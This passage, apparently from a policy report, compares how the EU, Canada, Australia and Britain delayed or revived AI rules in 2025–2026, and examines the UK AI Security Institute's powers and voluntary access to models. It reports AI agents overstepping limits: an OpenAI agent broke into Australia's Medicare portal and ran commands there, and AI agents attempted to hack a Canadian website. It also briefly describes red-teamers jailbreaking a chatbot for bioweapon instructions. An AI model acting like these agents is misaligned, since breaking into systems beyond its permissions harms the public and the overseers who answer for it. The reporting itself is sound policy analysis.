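The Act's exemption for existing systems strengthens this argument. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the duties for it begin does not have to meet them later unless its design changes significantly. Lawmakers kept this exemption and, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, applied it to every further unit of the same type and model. So if a company launches recruitment software in November 2027, it can still sell that version to private employers in 2030 without meeting the duties. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from launch.

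A significant change in design ends the exemption, and companies update most AI software often, so the loophole may cover fewer systems than it appears to. The original Act also made the exemption temporary for systems intended for public authorities, giving those already on sale when the duties began until August 2030 to comply. Even so, some systems launched during the delay will never have to comply.

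Missing standards did not have to delay the rules. No European standard for general-purpose models was finished by August 2025 either, but the Commission had experts draft the code of practice, and the duties on those models began on time. This approach was much easier with a few large developers than it would have been with thousands of companies making products from exam software to medical scanners. But the Commission could at least have tried interim guidance for the most harmful uses.

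On balance, the missing standards justify much of the delay, but they do not explain the permanent changes, such as the weaker training duty and the simpler rules for small firms. Lawmakers defended those changes as ways to reduce the burden on business. The new dates no longer depend on the standards, so if the standards slip again, companies could use the same argument to seek another delay in 2027.

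### How the political groups voted

On 26 March 2026 Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. On 16 June it approved the final deal by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The March figures by group come from counting the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), and the June figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

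| Group | Position | March: for / against / abstained | June: for / against / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right | 167 / 0 / 0 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 101 / 2 / 3 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 57 / 0 / 12 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 38 / 7 / 3 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
| The Left | Left | 9 / 25 / 3 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
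| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Right | 74 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | Nationalist right | 83 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right | 25 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| Members without a group | Mixed | 15 / 11 / 0 | 9 / 14 / 5 |
| Total | | 569 / 45 / 23 | 423 / 57 / 174 |

In March, every group except The Left supported the changes, from the Greens to the far right. By June, votes in favour from the three groups to the right of the EPP had fallen from 182 to 33. The EPP, the Socialists and Renew continued to support the changes and cast 338 of the 423 votes for the final law.

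The right withdrew its support because it wanted the law to go further, not because it wanted to protect the AI Act. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said that the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations shared this complaint. According to Pisonero Hernández, so did Renew, although most of its members voted for the law. The Patriots tried to have Parliament reject the deal, but lost by 468 votes to 135.

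Product rules may account for some of the right's change of mind. In March, Parliament wanted to allow lighter AI Act duties for products with their own safety laws, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law removed only machinery from the Act's direct rules and left the Commission to find other duplicate duties. Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who helped steer the law through Parliament, called this "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards".

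Members had to vote on the final package as a whole, so the totals probably overstate how many wanted to delay the high-risk duties. The Greens, for example, had objected to reopening the Act but welcomed the ban on nudification apps, and 35 of them voted for the package. The totals may also understate support for looser rules, because most of the abstentions came from groups that wanted to loosen them further.

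Members also divided by nationality. In June, seven French members voted for the law, nine voted against it and 57 abstained. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reported that those abstaining included liberals and Socialists as well as the nationalist right. Most of the Renew members who abstained in March were also French.

EPP and Renew politicians presented the same law differently. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who led the work with McNamara, told entrepreneurs, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. McNamara described the omnibus as a way to give companies legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. Both descriptions are accurate, which probably made it easier for the groups to agree.

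In the EU, the centre-left, liberals and centre-right voted openly to weaken and delay duties, and the organised opposition came mainly from The Left, which had 41 members voting in June. This fits the description of a retreat by consensus better than Britain's deferred law does, because Labour let its promise lapse and the Conservatives never forced a vote. However, most of the duties the EU weakened or delayed had little to do with frontier AI.

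### Did the EU demote frontier safety?

The omnibus mainly gave lower priority to protections against biased decisions and unsafe products. Someone rejected for a job or loan by an algorithm in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the EU had promised for August 2026. But the omnibus also added protections by banning intimate imagery and child abuse material. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover or €35 million.

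Developers of frontier models got no delay. Their duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as the original Act had planned. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AISI has none of these powers. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

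The omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, a larger role in supervising products built on them. The office can inspect premises, impose fines and accept binding promises from the companies it supervises. Lawmakers wrote that the Commission should give the office enough money and permanent specialist staff, but only in the introductory recitals, which do not bind the Commission to any budget.

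Three changes, however, did affect frontier AI. The Commission lost its power to formally approve a code of practice for the whole EU. This matters little, because a developer that refuses to follow the code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to obey the Act. The delay to high-risk duties matters more. If an electricity company lets a frontier model control part of the grid in 2027, the model's developer must assess systemic risks, but the Act's rules on human oversight of that use will not yet apply. Third, the Commission withdrew the liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims of any AI system, including a frontier one, to sue.

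None of these changes comes close to removing the frontier duties. The evidence supports the view that AI safety in the broad sense, which includes accidents and harm from ordinary systems, became a lower priority, but there is hardly any evidence that frontier safety did. Lawmakers agreed the text in May, before European leaders called that autumn for slower frontier development, so those calls cannot explain why the duties survived.

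The EU's position on frontier AI therefore differed from Britain's. Labour abandoned the duties it had promised to impose on a handful of developers in the same months that the Commission prepared to enforce similar ones. The European Parliament had voted for the Commission's new powers in 2024, so they were not a new decision in favour of safety, but both main camps had a chance to delay or weaken them in 2026 and did neither.

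## Did Canada and Australia follow the same course?

Canada and Australia began closer to Britain than to the EU. In 2024 each had a centre-left government that wanted a binding AI law but had not passed one, and by the end of 2025 both had stopped pursuing one. They diverged in 2026, when Australia promised mandatory rules for frontier developers after an AI agent broke into a government website, while Canada mainly put more money into testing and proposed a new international body.

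### Canada revived its privacy bill but not its AI bill

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, a term to be defined in later regulations. In late 2023 ministers proposed amendments adding duties for general-purpose systems, which would have covered frontier models.

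The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, ending its session. Prorogation kills every government bill that has not yet passed, so AIDA's failure is weak evidence about AI policy. No MP voted on AIDA that day, and an online harms bill died with it.

Mark Carney's government gave better evidence of Canada's course than the lapse of AIDA, the proposed general AI law, which was a political accident. In May 2025 Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister. Solomon soon suggested that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will analyze impact on jobs* (2026). By July 2026 the government had introduced bills on privacy, deepfakes and social media, according to BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon. It had brought back the earlier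 privacy and online harms bills in new forms but chosen not to revive AIDA.

The Conservatives, the main opposition party, criticised AIDA in the Commons before it lapsed, partly because it left so much to later regulations. Civil society groups that thought the bill too weak made the same complaint, so it is unclear whether the Conservatives wanted a clearer law with more regulation, or less regulation and no such law. Parliament was prorogued before a final vote on the bill, and Carney's government did not bring a replacement to a vote. Canada is therefore a weak test of whether the parties agreed to give AI safety less priority.

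### The Canadian strategy and the safety institute

Solomon promised a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, then by the end of March 2026. He had appointed a task force to advise on it, which critics thought leaned too far towards industry. Carney launched the strategy, called AI for All, on 4 June 2026.

Protection had become the first pillar of Canada's AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists modern privacy and online safety laws, stronger "national AI safety capabilities" and more secure government systems under that pillar. The other pillars include training, adoption by smaller firms, Canadian computing capacity and support for Canadian AI companies. *Federal government's new AI strategy will emphasize trust, minister says* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon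 called trust "absolutely vital" two days before the launch, and the department's release says that "trust makes adoption possible". British ministers had been making the same argument since 2023, and it is no better as evidence in Canada than it was in Britain.

Still, Solomon's language had changed a good deal in a year, before the summer's incidents with AI agents became public. Most of the new attention went to children, privacy and deepfakes, and a law on those subjects does not require anyone to test a frontier model before releasing it.

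The Canadian AI Safety Institute survived all of this. Trudeau's government founded it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In November 2026, Solomon said the government had invested another $50 million in it (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). The extra money makes it hard to say the institute was demoted, though it has no law to enforce.

### Canada's response to the agents

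AI agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026, apparently without success. The research firm Transluce discovered the attempts from requests that had passed through Portugal's national web archive. It said the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Canada's cyber security centre saw no sign that anyone had compromised government systems, according to LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website*.

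The Canadian government already had a consultation on AI transparency, which covered the oversight of agents and incidents. It closed on 23 September, a day before Australia disclosed a much more serious case. Canadian officials told reporters they were following the Australian events closely, according to Global News' *Canada watching OpenAI's Australia hack 'closely,' officials say* (2026).

On 10 November a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada had enough safeguards. He began with the point-of-use argument familiar from Westminster, saying that nobody can release an AI medical device in Canada without approval. But he then accepted that frontier AI was a "real concern" and described the alignment problem as a system that "goes rogue and does something else" than what its makers expected. Kanishka Narayan made no such exception for frontier AI when he defended Britain's system in December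 2025.

Solomon's remedies were mostly voluntary or international. Besides the money for the institute, he mentioned a partnership with Britain on alignment and a proposed Technology Stability Board, modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulators. Countries would use the board to work together on testing, incident reports and the release of models. Canada and Germany have also invested $150 million in Yoshua Bengio's attempt to build an AI that cannot go rogue. Solomon promised a digital regulator with "teeth to hold big tech accountable", but he spoke of it alongside laws on privacy and deepfakes, so its powers may not cover the testing of frontier models. Canada had accepted that there was a gap in its rules but had not committed to imposing a duty on developers that would fill it.

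### Australia's guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. They included risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and would also have covered the most capable general-purpose models. The proposals paper offered three ways to legislate. The most ambitious, Option 3, was a single AI act for the whole economy.

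A Senate committee endorsed Option 3 that November and wanted the law to name general-purpose models as high-risk, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. In additional comments, senators from the Coalition, the main centre-right opposition alliance, said they wanted to protect national security and democratic institutions without losing the jobs and productivity that AI might bring.

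Husic lost his ministry after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended relying on existing laws instead of the guardrails so as not to discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The National AI Plan of December 2025 emphasised investment and adoption, and left AI to be governed by existing laws and voluntary standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* says the government "dumped" its plan for an AI act.

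A week before the plan, ministers announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026. Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) took this as a sign of closer oversight to come, although the institute brought no new binding obligations. Britain and Canada kept institutes they already had, while Australia created one as it gave up its proposed duties. This was only partly a demotion of AI safety, since the government gained expertise even as it lost the prospect of legal powers.

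The Coalition's comments in 2024 suggest that it would not have fought for an economy-wide AI act a year later, though a statement about the December plan would be stronger evidence. Clearer dissent came from within Labor and from the Greens. By July 2026 Husic, now a backbencher, was saying that governments had tried self-regulation for decades and "found out that it didn't work", as quoted in FBC News' *'Getting this right': Labor unveils blueprint for AI* (2026). That month the Greens senator David Shoebridge accused the government of carving up Australia for "a handful of US tech billionaires", according to The Nightly's *News and politics*.

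### Albanese changed course before the breach was known

On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027, and an Office of AI in his department. He told the public about the Medicare portal breach ten weeks later, so the breach cannot explain his return to binding law.

But Albanese's speech, published as *AI in Australia's interests*, was not mainly about dangerous models. Its most detailed commitments were on data centres, which would have to pay for their grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and use as little water as possible. He also promised that artists would control the use of their work in training AI. He said the government was "serious about attracting frontier AI investment", and that Australia could lose that investment altogether if it tried to legislate for every risk.

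This was still a growth agenda, with conditions meant to win public consent. Five days later the government listed further priorities, including privacy, safety at work and a digital duty of care, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The law firm Lander & Rogers judged the new programme more targeted than the 2024 guardrails. Australia had returned to AI regulation, but not yet for frontier safety.

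### The Medicare portal breach

The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

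Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
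| 11 September | Agency staff first notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, rate its impact as "low" and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it in New York |

The company was responsible for most of the delay, but the government also handled the breach poorly. A ministerial briefing on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The next day an aide asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute, and the agency's security chief said no.

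The Medicare hack had a larger political effect than the damage would suggest. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Australians are attached to Medicare and were already suspicious of AI. In an August survey, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

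### The October hearing and the promised regulator

In August, Parliament appointed a committee of both houses, which questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said OpenAI had delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted more facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself.

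OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. Their support is useful, but reporting is among the less demanding duties a government could impose. Both companies were awaiting clearance for large Australian data centres whose computing power they had agreed to buy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

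Six days later the committee wrote to Albanese asking for independent safety audits of frontier companies and compulsory incident reports. It also wanted the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, to get early access to any frontier model trained in the country. The Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and the Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed the letter, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. A senior member of the opposition was now asking for more regulation of frontier AI, though Duniam's signature does not bind his party to vote for a law.

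On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to enforce "significant penalties". Frontier companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The institute would carry out the assessments. Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, including one to consider changing the criminal law. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The police had not begun investigating the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

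The committee's final report recommended that evaluators have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a dissenting report by independent senator David Pocock, who wanted stronger protection for copyright holders.

Albanese already had a law in preparation, which probably mattered. He could add frontier duties to the standards he had announced in July, whereas Solomon would have needed a new bill. The breach explains what Australia added to its law better than it explains Australia's decision to legislate.

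### The three countries compared

| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule promised | Binding rules for the few most powerful developers (2024) | AIDA, covering high-impact and, as amended, general-purpose systems (2022) | Ten guardrails for high-risk uses and the most capable models (2024) |
| Rule dropped | Postponed repeatedly; absent from the 2026 programme | Lapsed in January 2025; not revived | Dropped in the plan of December 2025 |
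| Institute | Kept | Kept, with more money | Announced in November 2025, as the rules were dropped |
| Main opposition's stance on the rule | Criticised the delay; leaned towards less regulation | Criticised the bill; unclear what it wanted instead | Wary of costs to growth in 2024; deputy chair backed frontier audits in 2026 |
| Later response | Burnham's "tipping point" warning | Money for testing, an international board, a digital regulator | A regulator and mandatory frontier duties, promised for 2027 |

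Canada and Australia largely followed the course Britain took in 2025. All three centre-left governments gave up or shelved binding AI rules, kept or founded an AI safety or security institute, and put adoption and investment first. In none of the three countries did the main opposition party clearly demand that the rules be revived.

Australia later showed that a government could reverse the turn to AI growth, at least in its promises. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that ministers had not yet published a draft law, a start date or any threshold for which companies the law would cover. Britain's Labour government was in much the same position in July 2024. The same Australian government had also proposed mandatory rules once before and dropped them fifteen months later.

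## Were the safety institutions kept in form while losing priority?

By the end of 2025 Britain, Canada and Australia each had, or had announced, a public institute for studying the dangers of AI, but none had a binding law on frontier developers. A government can easily keep an institute open if nobody has to act on its findings, so safety can lose priority even while the institute survives. Britain's AISI is the best case for checking whether this happened, because it is among the oldest and best-funded bodies of its kind and has worked under three prime ministers.

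### How an institution can weaken without closing

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often create offices and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A school or hospital looks legitimate if it has the expected structure. When that structure gets in the way of daily work, managers let the work depart from it and discourage close inspection of results, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A decoupled safety institute would have staff, a budget and a mission statement but do little serious testing.

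The political scientist Jacob Hacker described policy drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He studied American social programmes whose rules stayed much the same while work and family life changed, so the programmes covered fewer of the risks people faced. Drift can be deliberate, because politicians who cannot repeal a popular programme can still block attempts to update it. If this were happening to a safety institute, ministers would refuse requests to extend its powers as AI models became more dangerous.

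In a chapter of *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill list symbolic dismantling as one of several strategies for cutting a policy. Politicians announce a cut to please people who want one but leave the policy's substance alone. For a safety institute, the signs would be a public downgrade of safety followed by much the same spending and research as before.

### AISI's record from 2023 to 2026

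| | At first | Next | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Unchanged |
| Stated remit | "Minimise surprise" from advances in AI and enable its governance (2023) | The most serious risks, without bias or freedom of speech (February 2025) | Still the most serious risks |
| Budget | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of (2023) | £240 million in the spending review (June 2025) | £66 million a year |
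| Technical staff | 23 (early 2024) | Target of 50 to 60 (end of 2024) | More than 100 |
| Models tested | First tests before release (early 2024) | More than 30 in total (December 2025) | Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Research on loss of control | Part of the founding remit (2023) | Alignment Project launched (summer 2025) | 60 projects funded |
| Legal powers | None | None; ministers avoid a commitment (July and October 2025) | None; a peer proposes some |
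| Place in government | Science and technology ministry, DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office, from July 2026 |

The growth in staff is the clearest trend. The AI Safety Institute counted 23 technical researchers in a progress report, and the AI Security Institute's website now lists more than 100 technical staff, along with the £66 million. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, puts the whole workforce at only about 100, so the institute may define technical staff broadly, but it has grown several times over by either figure.

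The institute's funding is harder to trace. The same report mentions £360 million of government backing but no period, so this is probably a total over several years. The £240 million came from the £2 billion that the government set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. About an eighth of the money for Labour's growth plan went to the institute that studies AI's dangers. That share is small compared with computing and investment, but it is more than a government would spend on an institute it kept only for show.

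AISI also does real work. A reporter watched four of its experts use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions for making a biological weapon. The team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It also found that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than before. The same attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI therefore does not fit Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling.

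### What the renaming dropped and what continued

The AI Safety Institute had already been renamed twice. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces it from the Foundation Model Taskforce through the Frontier AI Taskforce, and finds that its purpose stayed the same under all three names.

Peter Kyle announced the institute's fourth name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. In the UK government's press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But according to the same release, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

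Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and repeated the warning that danger might come from the models themselves.

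The UK dropped its focus on bias, which is a safety problem in the broad sense, but not on loss of control. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) was therefore only partly right, though many people shared its interpretation at the time. In a written answer from October 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government still listed "risks from autonomous systems" in AISI's research. Some work on society continued too. AISI studies how AI can manipulate people, and in 2025 it published evidence that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

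Research on control expanded after the renaming. In the summer of 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The UK government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits worth up to £5 million. AISI announced that by February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects and had raised £27 million, some of it from outside partners. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan told an MP in March that AISI was studying how models might evade human control and how likely they were to act against their instructions.

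The renaming looks much like symbolic dismantling, because ministers removed the word "safety" and kept most of the safety work. The match is imperfect, because in Bauer and Knill's account politicians want credit for a cut, while Kyle denied making one and claimed to be strengthening protection. He may have hoped that critics of AI safety, including those in Washington, would notice the new name and that researchers would notice the promise of continuity, but there is no direct evidence of that motive.

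On the day of the renaming, ministers also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and said they wanted similar agreements with other leading developers. The Sovereign AI Unit, not AISI, had negotiated the partnership. But the government was now asking Anthropic both for help with growth and for permission to test its models, which gives ministers a reason to avoid a dispute over testing.

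### Whose decisions did the findings change?

AISI has changed how developers protect their models. Narayan told the same MP that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models, told the New York Times that developers try to fix the problems and report back.

The best-known case is Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test it in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. The findings informed security experts but did not determine who could use the model; Anthropic had already chosen not to release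 it to the public.

There is no public record of AISI stopping or delaying a release. It keeps much of its research private, so a confidential warning might have stopped or delayed one without outsiders knowing. Its influence on government is easier to see. Andy Burnham drew on AISI's judgement when he told a committee of MPs that AI's abilities might outpace human control.

A later version of decoupling fits this record better than the original. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described organisations that thoroughly carry out their stated activities, even though those activities are only loosely connected to the desired result. AISI tests models well, but if the desired result is that no company releases a model it cannot control, a good test achieves it only when the company chooses to act on the findings.

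### Legal powers stayed the same as models improved

AISI has never had legal power over developers, and ministers had several chances to say whether that would change. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. In a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Feryal Clark called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and defended regulation at the point of use, but did not mention the institute. When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, the minister praised AISI's research and again referred to existing regulators.

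By August 2026 Narayan was more open to a law. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. He defended the arrangements by saying that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers.

Peers then tried to add powers to a government cybersecurity bill. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments connected with statutory powers for AISI, citing the summer's incidents with AI agents, according to Mondaq. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience, but ministers rejected the idea.

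Hacker's idea of drift describes AISI's legal powers well. In early 2024 AISI was just starting to test models before release. By 2026 it was testing models that could carry out long cyberattacks, under the same voluntary terms. Labour had promised to put the institute into statute, so ministers knew about the gap. But drift doesn't describe AISI's staff, methods and research, which changed as the models did, and the ministers who left it without legal powers supported the institute and were not trying to weaken it.

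### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham abolished DSIT as soon as he became prime minister in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government and serves the prime minister. Narayan, previously a junior minister, became minister for AI with the right to attend cabinet.

The move raised AISI's rank but came with a growth agenda. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government moved AISI together with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services. It also created an AI Taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, prosperity and public services. AISI had already worked alongside people promoting AI when it was in DSIT.

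The more serious worry was disruption. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, and Matt Clifford called the decision to break up DSIT "a big mistake", as reported in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. AISI is vulnerable because it recruits people who could earn far more elsewhere. It pays at most £145,000 a year, except to its senior leaders, and some researchers have turned down packages worth millions.

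The AI Security Institute soon lost a full-time leader, though not because of the reorganisation. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

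Parliament has had little say in these changes. Kyle changed the institute's name and remit in a speech abroad, and Burnham moved it within days of taking office. Neither needed a vote, because AISI is part of a ministry and no act of Parliament defines its job. The opposition therefore had no vote when "safety" was downgraded in 2025, and would have none if a future prime minister decided to shrink the institute.

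Select committees may have to wait for answers to their questions. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee of MPs had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had now been offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The summer's upheaval may explain the delay. Still, such meetings are one of the few ways MPs can examine an institute that does much of its work in private.

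### How voluntary access can fail

Under voluntary access, the developer controls almost every stage of a test:

  1. The developer decides whether to submit a model, and when. AISI cannot demand one.

  2. It also decides how much AISI can see. The institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build the leading models, which makes it harder to know why a model behaves as it does.

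  3. AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether and how to fix it.

  4. The developer can release the model even if AISI thinks the remaining risk is too high.

  5. If the developer withholds its next model, AISI cannot penalise it.

A tester in this position has an incentive not to embarrass the companies it depends on. AISI seems to have resisted that incentive so far, since in 2026 it published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But AISI has no protection if a company stops cooperating, whether because the company takes offence or because its own government tells it to stop.

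The danger from foreign governments became obvious in June 2026, when the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Westminster Brief records that a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both Mythos and Fable before release. The testing relationship had survived until then, but it now depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

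On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to submit it to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026) also reported the refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

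Anthropic did not explain why it denied Britain access to its new AI model. Some British officials suspected that it had acted at the American government's request, but nobody confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story. The company had said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. One British government source feared that this was the start of a trend in which AISI would lose access to the most advanced models.

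The Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but said it could also help keep people safe and that he had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. The Cabinet Office said in its reply, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and that only the previous week it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of release.

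The Cabinet Office's reply was probably true, but it did not answer the concern, because a test of OpenAI's model reveals nothing about Anthropic's. It also did not deny the report, publicly ask Anthropic for the model or mention a legal power to obtain it. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. In August, Narayan had cited almost complete access as the strength of the voluntary system, but within weeks that access was in doubt.

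A statute would have solved only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, much as the European Commission can order a model off the European market. But the law would have less force over a model offered only to selected partners, and it could not override an American export ban. It would at least have given ministers something to bargain with and obliged a company selling in Britain to justify refusing a test.

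### The American institute and the international network

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an order by Joe Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

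Lutnick's renaming is a better example of symbolic dismantling than Kyle's, because Lutnick openly claimed credit for lifting a burden. NIST's standards are voluntary, so he had no legal limit to lift. The renamed centre would still make testing agreements with developers and examine risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also gained a more nationalist task, checking foreign models for hidden flaws and hostile uses.

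A body's name doesn't reliably show which safety work it keeps. NIST's partner group of companies and universities dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, it kept a group on bias in AI tools, a subject that AISI had given up.

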